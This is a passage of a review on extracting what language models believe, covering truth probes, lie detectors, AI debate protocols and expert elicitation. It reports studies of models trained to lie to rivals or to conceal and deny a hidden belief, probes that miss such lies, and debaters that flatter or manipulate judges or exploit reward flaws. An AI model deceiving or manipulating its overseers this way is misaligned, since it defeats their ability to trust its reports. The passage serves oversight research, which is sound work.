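Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". To remove the difference between the two words themselves, it subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are a probe's outputs for the two versions of a question, the method looks for weights that minimise

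$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right)^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2\right]$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term adds a penalty of 0.25 per question if it does. The loss is zero only if one version gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. When the prompt was made misleading by starting it with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled by the prompt, so this result rests largely on one model. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the probe's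 scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored better on the test questions, though they also described a way to decide without labels.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that many properties besides truth satisfy the formula. Suppose each prompt mentions what a character called Alice thinks the answer is. A probe that gives 1 to Alice's answer and 0 to the other has a loss of exactly zero, whether or not Alice is right. The same is true of any property that holds for exactly one of the two versions. The search finds whichever of these properties is most prominent in the activations, and that can be a character's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also argues that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference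 need not be knowledge.

### Negation, typos and translation

Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected to probes on more practical grounds. They took a probe that separated true statements from false ones and tested it on the same statements with a "not" added. It failed, even though its training data had covered the same facts.

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences might detect how strongly "Paris" and "France" are associated. They are just as strongly associated in "Paris is not in France", so the probe would rate this falsehood as true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) fitted new probes directly on negated statements, and these worked as well as the original probes. The model's activations therefore still separated truth from falsehood, and the problem was in the original probes. An obvious remedy is to add negated statements to the training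 set, as later probes do.

Other changes did more damage. For ten models and four sets of questions, Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order, or translated the statements into French and Spanish, then fitted and tested probes on the altered text. On simple facts, probes for Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as the text became less like ordinary English prose. P(True) got worse too. The decline was about as steep on only the questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

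Refitting the probe can't fix these cases, so Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is brittle. They may be right, but a typo can also garble the one name a statement depends on, and then no reader should be confident whether the statement is true. The effect of translation is harder to attribute to garbled text. Translation made the text no less probable under the model, yet it reduced the AUROC more than that probability would predict.

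Using larger models did not help much. With a small neural network as the probe, Haller and colleagues found the steepest decline in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, though P(True) was slightly more robust in larger models.

### When the truth is also the expected answer

Developers who want to catch a model lying usually have many examples of honest behaviour and few or none of deception, so they may fit a truth probe on the honest ones. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed how this can go wrong. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, and someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

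| | Ally, bit is 1 | Ally, bit is 0 | Rival, bit is 1 | Rival, bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With allies, the two rows are identical, so fitting a probe to the true bit is the same calculation as fitting one to the prescribed answer. No amount of data from allies can show which of them the probe detects. With rivals, the rows are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *A* for the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − *A* for the prescribed answer.

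Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game until it answered falsely every time a rival asked. On questions from rivals, a last-layer probe fitted only on questions from allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe fitted on questions from both groups scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable, though someone with only the first probe could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide it.

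The comparison shows that the bit could still be read from the activations, but not how much of the improvement came from the mix, because the mixed probe also had about twice as many examples. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may only have found a copy of that text. In a harder version, an instructed model had to work out the bit by comparing two queues. The mixed probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 and became accurate only in later layers, which suggests that it detected something the model had computed. However, none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version.

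A probe may also read information that has little effect on the model's behaviour. When Jayabahu pushed the deceptive Gemma's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, this is weak evidence of a belief, although information can affect an output in ways that such a push doesn't reveal.

Refitting a probe for every new prompt can also make it unreliable. Jayabahu used 14 instructions telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe on allies for each one. The AUROC with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under another instruction and then left unchanged, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 with rivals and the unchanged one scored 0.986, but both were perfect with allies, so testing them on more honest answers would not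 have revealed the difference.

Mixed examples are a good remedy where they exist, but they have to include lies that somebody has already identified. Developers may have no such examples from a model they haven't caught lying.

### Characters with false beliefs

Role-play separates truth from the expected answer more naturally. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character got about 100 questions on which its views conflict with the facts. The study tested whether probes would follow the character or the model's "default belief", which it defines as what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. It kept only questions on which the default belief was correct.

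At first, most earlier probes seemed to do well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer came after a prompt describing a character, and every true answer came after "You are a helpful assistant." A probe could have told them apart by the prompt alone. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also ran a test in which the true answer broke an instruction. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The probes differed mainly in the examples their designers had used to fit them:

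| Examples used to fit the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
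| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Not all truth probes fail when a model plays a character. Two of the earlier probes hardly changed when both answers followed the same prompt, while two others fell below chance. But in the last column, nearly all the earlier probes ranked the obedient answer above the true one, apparently because truth and obedience had gone together in their training examples.

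The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added training questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, so giving the true answer means disobeying. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since they designed these examples to separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive, because the training examples included no flat-earther prompts. The probe scored at least 0.900 on two Gemma models with both kinds of prompt.

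Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for particular confusions, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so something that none of the tests covered must have affected its score.

### "Did you lie?"

Cooney and colleagues developed the probe that uses this follow-up question. After the model answers something, the elicitor asks whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at the "yes" or "no". Because this method again relies on a question, the wording could affect the results. The researchers compared three wordings on 30 models prompted to lie or be honest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the probe identified correctly. The median was 0.82 for "Did you lie in the last message", 0.79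 for "Were you being honest with that response?" and 0.79 for "Was the answer you just gave truthful?"

The differences were larger for individual models and went in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.87 with "lie" and 0.73 with "honest", while Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70 with "lie" and 0.79 with "truthful". Because each wording had its own probe, the experiment shows that an elicitor can build a similarly good probe around any of the three questions, but it doesn't show that a probe built for one question would work as well with another.

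How a model came to lie made a bigger difference. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something. One acted on the belief that the user was female, for instance by choosing feminine forms in French, but denied knowing the user's gender. On such models, the follow-up probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.65, down from 0.81 on prompted lies. The accuracy of a probe fitted on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which is almost chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy occurred because the threshold no longer suited the new cases.

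The best detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only cases where that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage. This problem is hard to avoid, because testing a lie detector requires knowing what the model believes, and finding that out requires a method that already works on the same lie. The test therefore leaves out any lies that no method can detect.

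All the detectors did better on prompted lies when the models were more capable. Nobody has established whether the same holds for lies that come from training.

### Readings that change during a conversation

Long conversations change the positions that models state and can also change a probe's output. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted probes to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then kept the probes fixed while a user asked again, agreed, objected or supplied another answer.

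With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose by 0.38 on average when the user asked again and the model stuck to a wrong answer. The rise was still 0.32 on questions left out of the probe's training data. The reading also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. Tran concludes that the reading follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. This resembles Kumaran's finding that stated confidence reflects a readiness to stand by an answer. Part of the rise may be an effect of the second turn, since the probe was trained only on first answers.

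The result does not generalise well. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise on new questions. The change was close to zero in Qwen2-7B and negative in Mistral and Phi-4, and its direction in Qwen2.5-14B depended on what the user said. Disagreement between measures was more common. On the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B kept, P(True) rose by only 0.012, while the model's written confidence fell on average after the same message. Depending on the measure, a researcher could report that the model had become more confident, less confident or neither.

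Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a probe's readings can reverse completely. They fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B on general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Half of the training prompts first told the model that it was "opposite day", so that the probe couldn't just track the answer the model was about to give. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI system talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Readings for general questions hardly changed, but on questions about chakras the probe rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%.

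The reading changed even though Gemma hadn't written that conversation. In another script, two AI systems argued about whether they were conscious, and the reading switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Contrast-consistent search, which doesn't use labels, was also affected and usually did worse than chance on questions about a conversation's topic. The changes grew with model size; they were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion one.

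A reading can also change because the direction that separates true from false has turned. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle θ between the directions found with and without a relevant text in the prompt. If the separation keeps its size but turns by θ, an unchanged probe picks up only cos θ of it, which is half at 60° and nothing at 90°. Beyond 90°, the reading reverses. In four models, the angle was close to 90° in the early layers, fell sharply towards the middle, and then levelled off or rose. Texts that contradicted what a model had learned turned the direction further than texts that agreed with it.

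These angles may reflect agreement as well as truth. Adarsh and colleagues told the model to support or refute each statement and compared the activations, so for any single statement, the difference between a true and a false completion is also the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with it.

### An error or a changed belief?

People's answers also depend on wording, on what they have just read and on the role they think they should play. The effects of layer, word position, threshold and training examples are specific to probes, because a probe's output gets its meaning from the examples used to train it. This is why a probe can pass every check on honest answers and then give the reverse of the correct reading when the model lies.

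When a reading changes with the context, the first thing to check is whether the context contained evidence, as with a user's opinion. A "not" or a change of writing style provides none, once the elicitor has allowed for the meaning. If the reading goes wrong in such a case, refitting the probe helps to find the fault. If the new probe succeeds in the new context, as with negation, the old one was wrong. If the new probe fails too, as with typos, the activations at that point may no longer contain the answer in a form this kind of probe can use.

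Role-play is harder to classify. After the conversation about chakras, the probe was wrong about chakras but correctly predicted what the model would say next. Lampinen and colleagues think the changes reflect the role rather than a change in what the model believes, and the fact that the reading switches with every speaker in a script supports them. On the interpretationist view, a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour, so whether the model's belief changed depends on which behaviour the elicitor wants to predict. Someone monitoring the conversation needs to know what the character will assert and act on, while someone who wants the model's estimate of a fact needs a reading that stays the same when the character changes. Von Klinski and colleagues' default belief is a reasonable definition of that second target, at least for facts on which the ordinary assistant gives a consistent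 answer.

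## Debate as a way to extract what a model believes

A probe needs examples that someone already knows to be true or false, and it can fail on the cases people most want to check. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to look for the first one's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge without help.

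### Two debaters and a judge

Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but the dispute has narrowed to a claim the judge can check.

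It is unclear whose belief debate measures. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their answers and may even choose the same one. Many later experiments assign the sides, so a debater's claims reveal nothing directly about what it believes, just as a defence lawyer's speech doesn't reveal whether the lawyer thinks the client is innocent. Debate produces a judge's verdict, which tracks the debaters' knowledge only if the truth is easier to defend. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

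After training, developers can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer as its report. By then, the model has learned to give whichever answer it expects would win a debate. The reporter in the diamond example had a similar incentive, but a debate adds an opponent who gains by telling the human about the photograph in front of the camera.

### When winning favours honesty

A simple calculation shows what the reward encourages. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a debater thinks answer A is right with probability *b*. The opponent will defend whichever answer the debater doesn't choose, and the judge picks the true answer with probability *w*. If the debater argues for A, its chance of winning is

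$$bw + (1-b)(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2b-1)\left(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With *b* = 0.7 and *w* = 0.8, this is 62%, so the debater should argue for the answer it believes. If *w* falls below one half, the debater does better arguing for the answer it thinks is false. The choice reveals only whether the belief is above or below 50%, since a debater with *b* = 0.99 would also argue for A.

A high average *w* isn't enough to make honesty the best strategy on every question. Suppose the true side wins 90% of debates on four fifths of the questions and 30% on the rest. It then wins 78% overall, but a debater that can tell the two groups apart wins more often by lying on the second group, where the judge is also least able to notice.

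Letting debaters state probabilities doesn't solve the problem if the reward still depends on winning. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. A debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. They therefore recommend a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest debater scores 0.02 less when the claim is true and 5.3 more when it is false, an average advantage of about 0.09.

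Even debaters who know the truth may have no reason to state it if the debate is too short. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a model in which debaters take turns revealing facts, and each earns more the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. For example, suppose a lamp is on if an odd number of its three switches are up. The judge starts with no idea which switches are up, and each debater may reveal one. After both have done so, the judge still thinks the lamp has a 50% chance of being on, so the best answer for both debaters is "50%", although both know whether it is on. If each could reveal three switches, either debater could show all of them, and the right answer would win. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that debate in their model favours the truth if each debater can reveal as many facts as the answer depends on.

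Irving and colleagues tested whether debate rewards honesty, using images of handwritten digits. A search program played both debaters, who saw the whole image and revealed six pixels between them. The judge was an image classifier that saw only those pixels. Given six random pixels, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When one debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, so honesty was easier to defend than it would be in ordinary conversation.

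### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate is most attractive when the full argument for an answer is too long to read. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. Bob asks her to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the counts add up to her total, at least one must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add a few counts and check whether one number is prime.

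This works because Bob can tell which half contains the error. Now suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but not to find its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which one, he could factor the number, and much of cryptography relies on that being practically impossible. He can only guess, so after ten rounds he has one chance in 1,024 of having picked the false claim every time.

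Barnes and Christiano found that in debates between people about physics, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but neither could fault at any particular step. They call this the obfuscated-argument problem. One way to build such an argument is to keep adding plausible subclaims that would be true if the desired conclusion were true and otherwise have about an even chance of being true. The debater soon has several false subclaims to use in support of the conclusion.

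The judge can't easily penalise such arguments, because honest ones can look the same. Whether the argument is honest or not, one debater presents a long argument and says that each step is very probably right, while the other says that there must be an error somewhere. A judge who checks one random step will almost always find it correct. Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, since an honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no such explanation for the physics questions.

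Debate can't extract every belief. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something because of long experience, but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even a short computation by an AI system can become far too long when expanded into steps a human can judge.

### Giving the doubter probabilities to defend

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then has to pick one and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim until they reach a question that a human can answer.

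If Bob gives a subclaim probability *p*, Alice's reward for challenging it is proportional to

$$a\,(z - p)$$

where *a* is 1 if she says that *p* is too low and −1 if she says it is too high. In the last round, *z* is the human's answer, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the program draws *z* from Bob's probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so Alice also earns money when his estimates contradict each other in the way she predicted.

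Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so her overall claim fails. If she says that one of his estimates is too high, she gains 0.9 when that subclaim is the false one and loses 0.1 otherwise. Her average gain is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, so she would have to know which subclaim is false to win.

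Bob's probabilities can be wrong about individual subclaims, as long as Alice can't predict which way they are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can always find such probabilities with limited extra computation, though the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem.

But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by expressing a little doubt about every step. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a way to win only if her argument is stable, which means that small chances of error in the subclaims cause only a small chance of error in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority would mean overturning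 a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ is 4.

The protocol is much less useful for a chain of 1,024 steps that must all be right. When Alice splits the chain in half ten times, ρ is only 2 at each split, but the effects multiply. The bound on Bob's computation grows with (2¹¹)², or about 4 million, so checking every step would take less computation. The protocol saves computation when many pieces of evidence support a conclusion that doesn't depend on any one of them. As a precaution, it rejects an honest argument that is too fragile, and so fails to extract what the prover knows.

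### Which side models choose

The theory assumes that debaters will do whatever wins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested what models do without training for debate. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeating each question five times and taking the most common answer as the model's prior belief. They dropped questions on which at least one model changed its answer after a rewording, which left 145 of 300.

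The researchers then described a judge whose personality suggested the opposite view, and let the models choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would presumably favour, but rarely switched without the description. Switching is a kind of sycophancy, but it is also a sensible way to win. Debaters who choose their side don't have to lie, but they still have a reason to if it would help them win, so their choice is not a reliable sign of what they believe.

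All four models were more persuasive when they defended their prior belief. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared many of the debaters' opinions. In the debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, it chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. If most models lean the same way on a dilemma, a debater arguing for its own view will usually be arguing for the judge's view too. Changing the judge's opinion while keeping the debaters the same would distinguish between the two explanations.

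GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without being told which side the model believed. It rated the arguments against the model's own belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. A well-written argument is therefore no sign that its author believes it. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and leads to more elaborate stories, as it does in people, but they doubt how far this applies to AI systems.

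### Both sides expect to win

An elicitor could instead ask each debater privately how likely it is to win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) did this after each of three speeches, in 60 debates between ten models on policy questions. Since exactly one side wins, the two probabilities should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up at least 75% sure of winning.

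When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their average still rose, from 50.0% to 57.1%. In that case, starting confidence ranged from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini. College debaters in an earlier study by Meer and Van Wesep were about as overconfident as the models, averaging 65%, but their answers varied much more.

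The rise in confidence is a clearer sign of error than the high starting point. A debater that expects to be more confident after the next speech should already be more confident now, so a rational debater's confidence shouldn't rise on average. Both sides also read the same earlier speeches, and a speech that improves one side's chances must reduce the other's by the same amount.

Prasad and Nguyen didn't reward models for accurately estimating their chances of winning, and the models may have been partly acting as confident advocates. But showing the estimates to both sides made little difference, so bluffing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model may also become more confident from reading its own arguments, much as models are overconfident when asked whether their own answers are true. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the effect may be much larger or smaller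 in current ones. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show whether a debater believes its side is right, since a skilled liar can correctly expect to win.

### Speaking order

Speaking second can legitimately help a debater, who can choose the best reply after hearing the other side. Kovařík and Carey prove that in their model speaking second is never a disadvantage. In the digit experiment with six pixels, the honest debater won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

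A judge may also give too much weight to the last thing it reads. In Carro and colleagues' debates with alternating speeches, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of models, well beyond what chance would produce. The experiment can't show how much of this came from better replies and how much from the judge's preference for the last speech. Irving and colleagues had suggested having both sides speak at the same time, running each debate twice, once in each order, or giving one side a handicap, as players do in Go.

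People may favor the side that speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker in 63% and 59% of cases, respectively. However, the study used only four stories and fixed the speaking order within each, so the first speakers may simply have had the stronger case in some of them.

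### Style and the judge's verdict

That experiment was mainly meant to test whether rhetorical style could sway people. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles that exploit known weaknesses in human judgment, such as a tendency to trust long or technical-sounding text. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

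None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few judges per style to tell them apart. The largest estimate was for longer arguments, which also contained an extra supporting reason, so that effect may not be due to style alone.

The researchers had also selected the debates for their effect. They showed each one to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore reflect what a debater can achieve after testing its arguments on AI judges, not the effect of a typical attempt. This may be the more relevant figure for training, since a debater rewarded for winning will also keep the tactics that persuade judges.

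People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the tactics may have protected them, but they identified the side after giving their verdict, and people who already distrusted a side may have been more likely to call it manipulative.

A shift of this size matters most when debates are close. Suppose the true side would win 57% of the time without such tactics. If only the liar uses them and gains 8.6 points, the true side wins about 48% of the time, and lying becomes the better strategy. If both sides use them, the effects may cancel out, but the developers will have trained both debaters to write manipulatively.

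### Do judges reach the truth more often?

Despite these problems, debate has helped human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements and answered questions, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

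Part of the rise could be due to chance. People guessing between two statements should be right half the time, so a group that starts at 41% should move closer to 50% if its members guess again. But two other groups started near 50% and also improved after reading debates, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither increase was statistically significant alone, but both make it less likely that the main result was due to chance. The improvement was largest when the researchers combined people's verdicts by weighted voting, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

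Verdicts were also more likely to be right when people were confident in them after the debate. In the two groups that judged without AI partners, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Only about a quarter of verdicts met that threshold. An elicitor could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts to trust.

The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when the researchers hadn't given the judges any prior beliefs:

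| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew far more than the human participants, so they had less to learn from a debate and more room to be misled by it. A debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when the prompt gave it a false general belief, and raised it from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true. Irving and colleagues had worried that human judges might likewise accept whatever fits their existing beliefs. However, Claude may only have been playing the role its prompt described.

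Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps AI judges. Without assigning sides, they had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. Their score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

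Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of five model pairings, compared with hearing only the proposer, and made no clear difference for the other two. One of the three gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. This is especially useful in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat it.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, neither was true. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, for example, the smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. Five pairings are too few to show which condition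 matters more.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference. Where debate worked, the judge's score was also within 3 points of the critic's own. The verdict was therefore largely the critic's opinion, which Elasky and colleagues could have obtained by asking the critic directly. Asking directly would be enough if the critic had no reason to mislead, and their critic had not been trained to win.

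Most of these experiments only instructed models to debate and did not train them to, so they tested judges and prompts more than the incentive that Irving and colleagues proposed. Some other studies have trained debaters. According to Carro and colleagues' 2026 review of earlier work, Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, which made the debaters more accurate but also taught them to exploit the judge. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models given ordinary training on an AI model's ratings.

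## Protocols built to reduce distortion

A debater has a reason to look for errors in an opponent's answer, but not for errors that the question caused. An elicitor can address question-caused errors by designing the protocol so that the average report *f*(*b*, *m*) stays close to the belief *b*, or by accepting the distortion, estimating *f*, and working backwards from the report to the belief.

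### Five experts and a facilitator

Statisticians and ecologists have done much of the work on preventing distortion, because they often need numbers that only experts can supply. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a package of forms, slides and software for this purpose. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes a workshop he led in 2014, in which five experts judged how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 in the UK would change by 2035.

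The experts first reviewed a dossier of evidence, which was meant to stop them relying on whatever came to mind most easily. They also agreed on an exact definition of the quantity. (The panelists who misread a question about votes as one about probabilities show what can go wrong without this step.)

Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. To counter overconfidence, the facilitator asks experts to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside their range. If they would believe it, the range is too narrow. Each expert next estimates the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to lie above or below, and then the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts.

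The experts supply all these numbers themselves, so the facilitator introduces no anchors. O'Hagan had tested the effect of supplying numbers on about 180 people taking his courses. He asked them how likely it was that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales, and how likely it was that more than 2 million did. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average to both questions than those asked about 2 million first.

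But asking for values tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. SHELF therefore fits the final distribution to quartiles or similar values near the middle and does not rely on 95% limits, which people seem unable to judge. In another of O'Hagan's exercises, people planned a taxi ride that normally took 33 minutes. Their first upper limit averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a time they were 95% confident of or one they were "almost sure" of. The exercise involved only one small class, but it suggests that people interpret both phrases as "very likely".

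The experts reveal their answers only after everyone has written them down, so junior people can't copy senior ones. After a discussion, they agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing it, so people who still disagree don't have to pretend otherwise. At this stage the facilitator names three values and asks for their probabilities, because so many numbers have already come up that three more should do little harm. The facilitator also checks for groupthink by comparing the group's uncertainty with the spread of the individual answers. In the 2014 workshop, the group gave a rise of more than 4% a 20% chance, although only one expert had privately given it less than a 25% chance. The experts had reasons, but O'Hagan admits that nobody recorded them.

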